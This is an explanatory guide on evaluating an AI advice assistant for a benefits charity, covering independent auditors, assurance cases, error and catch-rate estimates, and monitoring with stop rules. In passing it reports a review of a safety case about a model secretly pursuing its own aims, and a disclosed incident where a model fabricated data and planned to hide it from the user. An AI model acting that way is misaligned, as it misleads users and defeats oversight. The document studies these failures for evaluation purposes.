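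Some screening is reasonable, since an assessor could carry secrets to a rival. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices, but adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Based on the published terms, the critics have the stronger argument for now. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader access, will be a fair test of OpenAI's reply.

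Money is a harder problem, because a consultant who hopes to keep a client has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks for it. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

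METR and Transluce avoid this by taking no fee, but they still need the company's cooperation. METR's website lists 15 evaluation reports on models, 12 of them made in partnership with a developer. The other three, made without company involvement, all cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator that offended Anthropic or OpenAI might find it much harder to do the next evaluation. METR has published severe criticism anyway, which is the best evidence that an evaluator can withstand this pressure.

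As remedies, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

Anybody can call themselves an AI auditor. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues say standard training and accreditation for the job are only just beginning. Brundage and colleagues would like a programme that certifies auditors by level and speciality. They would also like an oversight body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the one for auditors of American public companies. They worry, too, that auditing could turn into box-ticking. Accreditation could easily make that worse if it turned today's immature methods into a fixed checklist.

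In the meantime, assessors can at least publish their working conditions in a common form. Transluce will do this by following AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. A statement like that answers most of the fifth question, and an assessor who can't make it should explain why.

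### An outside check on a small budget

None of these assessors will examine the manager's assistant with the instructions and search her supplier added. Even the cheapest of the four levels would cost far more than her service could afford. But Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried their method on something closer to her scale, a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. Their method involves interviewing the people responsible for a system, comparing their practices and results with a rubric, and recommending improvements. The evidence that it works is limited, since they tried it on only two systems and interviewed six experts.

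A simpler option would be to ask another advice charity to lend her an experienced adviser for two days, in return for the same favour later. The visitor would choose 100 answers at random from the service's own records, not from a selection made by the supplier or the manager. Grading them against the official rules would take about eight hours, at five minutes each. The visitor could spend the remaining time asking staff, in private, what they do when the assistant seems wrong.

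The same six questions apply to this check. The claim would be the one she has already written down, that at most 5 in 100 answers contain a material error. Before the work starts, she and the visitor should agree that the charity's trustees will get the report at the same time as she does, and that she may correct facts but not conclusions. The report should name the model version and the date, and it should lapse when the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the search, or when the government changes the rules.

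## How to decide whether a system is good enough for a given use, and when to decide again

The manager now has a test result, the supplier's replies to her questions and perhaps a visiting adviser's report, and she has to decide whether her staff may use the assistant. Her test measured how often the assistant is wrong, but an error harms a client only if the adviser misses it. She therefore needs a claim about the answers that clients receive: "When our advisers use this version of the assistant for benefits questions under this year's rules, fewer than 1 in 200 answers that reach clients contain a material error."

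A limit of 1 in 200 would allow about 150 wrong answers among the 30,000 she expects next year. She and the charity's trustees have to judge whether that is tolerable, because no test can determine the right limit. They should do so before they know the assistant's error rate.

### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with each claim tied to evidence. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety. The top claim rests on sub-claims that should together be enough to establish it. The case also lists *defeaters*, doubts that would undermine a claim or its evidence if correct.

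| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes a material error on fewer than 2.5% of questions | The 400-question test found 3% | Clients now ask different questions, or the answer key has mistakes |
| Advisers catch at least 80% of those errors | None, only the manager's guess | Advisers skip the check when the waiting room is full |
| An adviser checks every answer before a client gets it | The service's written procedure | Staff read answers out over the phone as they appear |
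| The assistant in use is the one she tested | The supplier's promise to give notice of changes | The supplier changes the system prompt without telling her |

If all four hold, fewer than 2.5% × 20%, or 0.5%, of the answers that reach clients are wrong. The table is already useful because it shows her that half the argument depends on a guess about her own staff.

The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and industries including offshore energy and carmaking have since adopted it. Engineers in these industries start the case while designing the system and revise it until the system goes out of service.

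AI developers now use safety cases for their most dangerous models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one before the company releases a model that has reached certain levels of ability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before the release. Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose, and since April 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of them. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers mostly write AI safety cases at the end of development and argue that a model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that its test flights are only part of the evidence.

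### The claim fails

The manager's test found material errors in 3% of answers, with an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. If her staff catch 80% of the errors, about 0.6% of all answers will reach clients with a material error, or about 1% at the top of the interval. That is about 180 wrong answers a year, and possibly over 300, when the limit is 150.

The claim could still be true, since the bottom of the interval gives 0.3%. But whoever wants to use the assistant has to show it is true, and this evidence doesn't. She can test more, improve the checking, or narrow the scope by telling staff not to use the assistant for clients who have just separated, whose cases accounted for 8 of the 12 errors.

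| Remedy | Errors reaching clients | At the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Test 1,000 more questions, with the same error rate | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Raise the catch rate to 90% | 0.3% | 0.52% |
| Leave out recent separations | 0.2% | 0.53% |
| Leave out separations and raise the catch rate to 90% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

More testing helps least, because it doesn't improve any of the answers. It would support the claim only if the true error rate were already below 2.5% and her first sample had, by chance, contained an unusually high share of errors.

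Better checking works on every topic but takes time. If opening the official page adds two minutes to each answer, that adds up to 1,000 hours a year. Citizens Advice, a British charity, had stricter rules when it piloted an assistant called Caddy in six local offices, according to Stanford Law School. A supervisor had to review every response, and Caddy could use only approved sources.

Excluding separations from the assistant's scope would remove only 5% of enquiries, but it depends on advisers recognising them, and a client may not mention a separation until the third phone call. If advisers missed half of these cases, the assistant's error rate would be about 2% instead of 1%.

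#### A scope chosen after the test

Another weakness of the 0.2% in the table is that the manager chose the new scope by looking at where the errors were. Suppose the assistant had a 3% chance of error on every question, whatever the topic. If she sorted the 400 questions into 20 topics of 20, luck alone would spread the 12 errors unevenly, and the five worst topics would typically contain about eight of them. Dropping those five topics would leave about four errors in 300 questions, or 1.3%, even though the assistant's true error rate on the remaining topics would still be 3%.

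Eight errors in 20 questions is far too many to be luck, so leaving out separations very probably helps. She still needs new questions to find out how much. If she tests 500 on the remaining topics and finds five errors, the top of the interval would be 2.3%, and the claim would pass, at 0.46%. With six errors, it would fail. If the true error rate is 1%, she has about a 60% chance of passing with 500 questions and about 95% with 1,000, so the bigger test may be worth the extra grading.

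### Do staff really catch 80%?

The catch rate matters as much as the error rate and is easy to overestimate. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people came close to 80% when they had the source text, but not when they had an AI explanation.

The study closest to the manager's situation is less encouraging. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each about food assistance. Some caseworkers saw no suggestions, and the rest saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set anywhere from 53% to 100%. On 35 questions for which some participants got a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time, compared with 18.5% for those who saw the wrong suggestion. On the easy questions, the figure fell from 75% to about 30%, so wrong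 suggestions led some caseworkers to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Caseworkers' perceptions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so an adviser with the official page open should do much better. But if the manager's staff caught only 18.5% of errors, about 1 answer in 40 would still contain a mistake when it reached a client.

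She can measure how often her advisers catch wrong answers by planting some, as she did to check her graders. Over a month she adds 50 wrong answers, modelled on the assistant's real mistakes, to the advisers' work, and a colleague stops any they miss before a client sees them. If the advisers catch 40, the interval runs from 67% to 89%, which is too wide to support a claim of 80%. If they catch 45, it starts at 79%. If the assistant also makes no more than five errors on 500 fresh questions, the share of wrong answers reaching clients would stay just under 0.5%, even with both rates at the worst end of their intervals.

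The rate may also fall after she has measured it. An adviser who reads 11 answers a day will see an error about once every three days, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Gosciak and colleagues did not see agreement with the chatbot rise over their 45 questions, but those were answered in a single sitting, so the result may not hold for an adviser who has seen a year of good answers.

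A more accurate assistant could therefore leave clients worse off. If an update cut the error rate from 3% to 2%, but staff checked less carefully and caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, the wrong answers reaching clients would rise from 0.6% to 0.8% of all answers. The manager should keep planting a few errors every month and tell staff that she does, so that they have a reason to keep looking.

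### Compared with what?

The assistant did not meet the 1-in-200 limit, but the manager's advisers might not meet it either. Suppose the advisers answered the same 400 questions without the assistant, and the graders found material errors in 8 of their answers, or 2%. At that rate, clients would get about 600 wrong answers a year without the assistant, compared with 180 with it. Rejecting the assistant for missing the limit would then leave clients with more than three times as many wrong answers.

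This depends almost entirely on how well advisers check the assistant's answers. If the assistant is wrong 3% of the time, advisers have to catch a third of its errors just to match the 2% error rate they achieve alone. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, who had no references to consult, caught well under a third of the chatbot's errors. They still did better overall with a good chatbot, because it was seldom wrong. Caseworkers averaged 49% without suggestions and 76% with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. The questions were deliberately hard, so neither score shows how often caseworkers are wrong in ordinary work.

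Refusing the assistant also means giving up any time it would save. Saving five minutes an answer would free 2,500 hours a year, enough to see many clients whom the service now turns away. But the manager should measure the saving before she counts on it. In the Los Angeles experiment, the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. Caseworkers may also use the assistant less over time, as they tended to with a similar chatbot, according to Digital Government Hub's summary of a report that included a 14-week live pilot.

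An error count doesn't show whether the same mistake is being repeated. Twelve advisers working separately make different mistakes, while an AI assistant using an outdated page may give the same wrong limit to every client the limit affects. The repeated error does more damage in a week, but it is also easier to trace and correct.

If the comparison favours the assistant, the manager can reasonably make the second claim, that clients get fewer wrong answers than they do now, but she shouldn't pretend to have established the first. A useful principle from British safety regulation is to reduce a risk until reducing it further would take money and effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Leaving out separations and showing the official passage beside each answer take little of either, so she should do both even if the trustees would accept 0.6%.

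### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and it exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, but it missed this danger. The official 2009 review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blamed a "widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'" because it had flown for 30 years.

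Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, gave more detail in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, and few people at the base that flew the Nimrods knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, open or not properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename such documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but not the new name.

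He still thinks safety cases are invaluable when people use them properly. The usual remedy for bias in a safety case is to have someone argue against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter form of the method, calls for actively searching for defeaters and for *counter-cases*, which argue the opposite of the top claim.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. The company had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Part of the argument was that human staff under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers gave the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a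 counterexample, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anybody hiding anything. They also found that the case never defined "severe harm" or stated what would make it invalid. Google DeepMind had listed some reasons its argument might fail, but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little input from the company. Their work shows that outsiders can find real gaps with modest effort, but not that the model was dangerous. Listing defeaters can also become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters suffers from the same confirmation bias it is meant to correct.

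The manager could ask whichever adviser most dislikes the assistant to take half a day to write a page beginning "More than 1 in 200 answers will be wrong, because". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to handle each defeater, or reason to doubt the claim: refute it with evidence, change something so that it no longer applies, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For example, if the adviser has heard colleagues reading answers out over the phone, the manager can't refute that, but she can require them to call the client back. If she can't handle a serious doubt in any of these ways, the claim fails.

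### When to decide again

The decision covers one version of the assistant, used by one group of people under one year's rules. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when a condition fails. The manager can attach the same kind of list to her case.

| What changes | What could go wrong | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New errors replace the old ones | The full test |
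| System prompt | Shorter answers leave out exceptions | A fixed set of questions, then the full test if the results differ |
| Filter | The assistant stops answering harmless questions about fraud | The high-risk questions and their harmless counterparts |
| Search source | Last year's pages come back | Every question about rates and limits |
| User group | New volunteers catch fewer errors than experienced advisers | The planted errors |
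| Benefit rules | Right answers become wrong | The answer key, then the questions it affects |

If clients were to use the assistant themselves, nobody would be checking the answers at all, and she would need a new case.

A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI put GPT-6 Luna into the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October, mainly to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model OpenAI had used in August. OpenAI published those results, but a supplier that builds on a model may not pass such news on to its customers.

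#### An update that made things worse

Sometimes the developer doesn't notice either. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default, because long waits made the screen seem frozen.
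- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an hour's inactivity. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the assistant forgot why it was doing things.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the word limit, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't easily tell them from the usual complaints, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem. It had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

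Direct access to the models was unaffected throughout, so a customer who had tested the model that way would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and plans to release riskier changes gradually.

### A monitoring plan

Pratt writes in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that companies assessing AI systems get fewer requests for monitoring after release than for any other service. The manager can do most of this monitoring herself in a few hours a week.

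**Regrading a sample.** Each week an adviser who didn't handle the cases regrades 25 randomly chosen answers, comparing what the assistant wrote with what the client received. This takes about two hours, and the manager can estimate both the error rate and the catch rate from the results. Small changes take a long time to detect, because after 12 weeks she will have 300 answers, and if the claim is only just true, one or two wrong answers among them will have reached clients.

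The weekly check with 30 questions catches only large changes, so she also keeps 100 questions from the test and asks them again every month and after any update. Suppose an update makes eight right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. She should replace some of the questions each quarter, because the supplier can see them.

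**Complaints and incidents** should be logged with the date, the exact conversation, the system version, what the client was told and who noticed the problem. Help Net Security points out that an assistant's output can depend on small differences in wording or on what came before, so a fault is hard to reproduce without the exact conversation. The log should also include errors that staff caught in time and odd behaviour that did no harm. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. News.at's *OpenAI machte weitere KI-Probleme öffentlich* reports that in one case the model couldn't find the data a user wanted, so it invented some and at first planned not to tell the user.

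A log also shows what a normal month looks like. If the service usually gets two complaints a month about wrong advice, it would get six or more by chance less than 2% of the time, so the manager should look into six complaints even if each has a plausible explanation.

**Set a threshold for stopping.** She writes this down before the assistant goes into use, when nobody yet depends on it. Staff stop using the assistant if:

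- one answer puts a client in danger, for example by revealing an address
- five of the 300 regraded answers in any 12-week period reached clients with a material error
- the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the search without notice, until she has rerun the fixed set.

If the true rate is 0.5%, the second rule will wrongly stop the assistant in about 2% of 12-week periods. If advisers no longer check and the full 3% gets through, the rule will stop the assistant about 95% of the time. If the rate is 1%, twice the limit, the rule will stop the assistant less than 20% of the time, so she should also add up the results over the whole year.

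Someone on duty has to have the authority to stop the assistant without asking the manager first, and advisers need enough practice with the official pages to work without it the same day. Before the assistant goes back into use, the manager should know what caused the fault and have rerun the questions that exposed it, even if the supplier says it is fixed.
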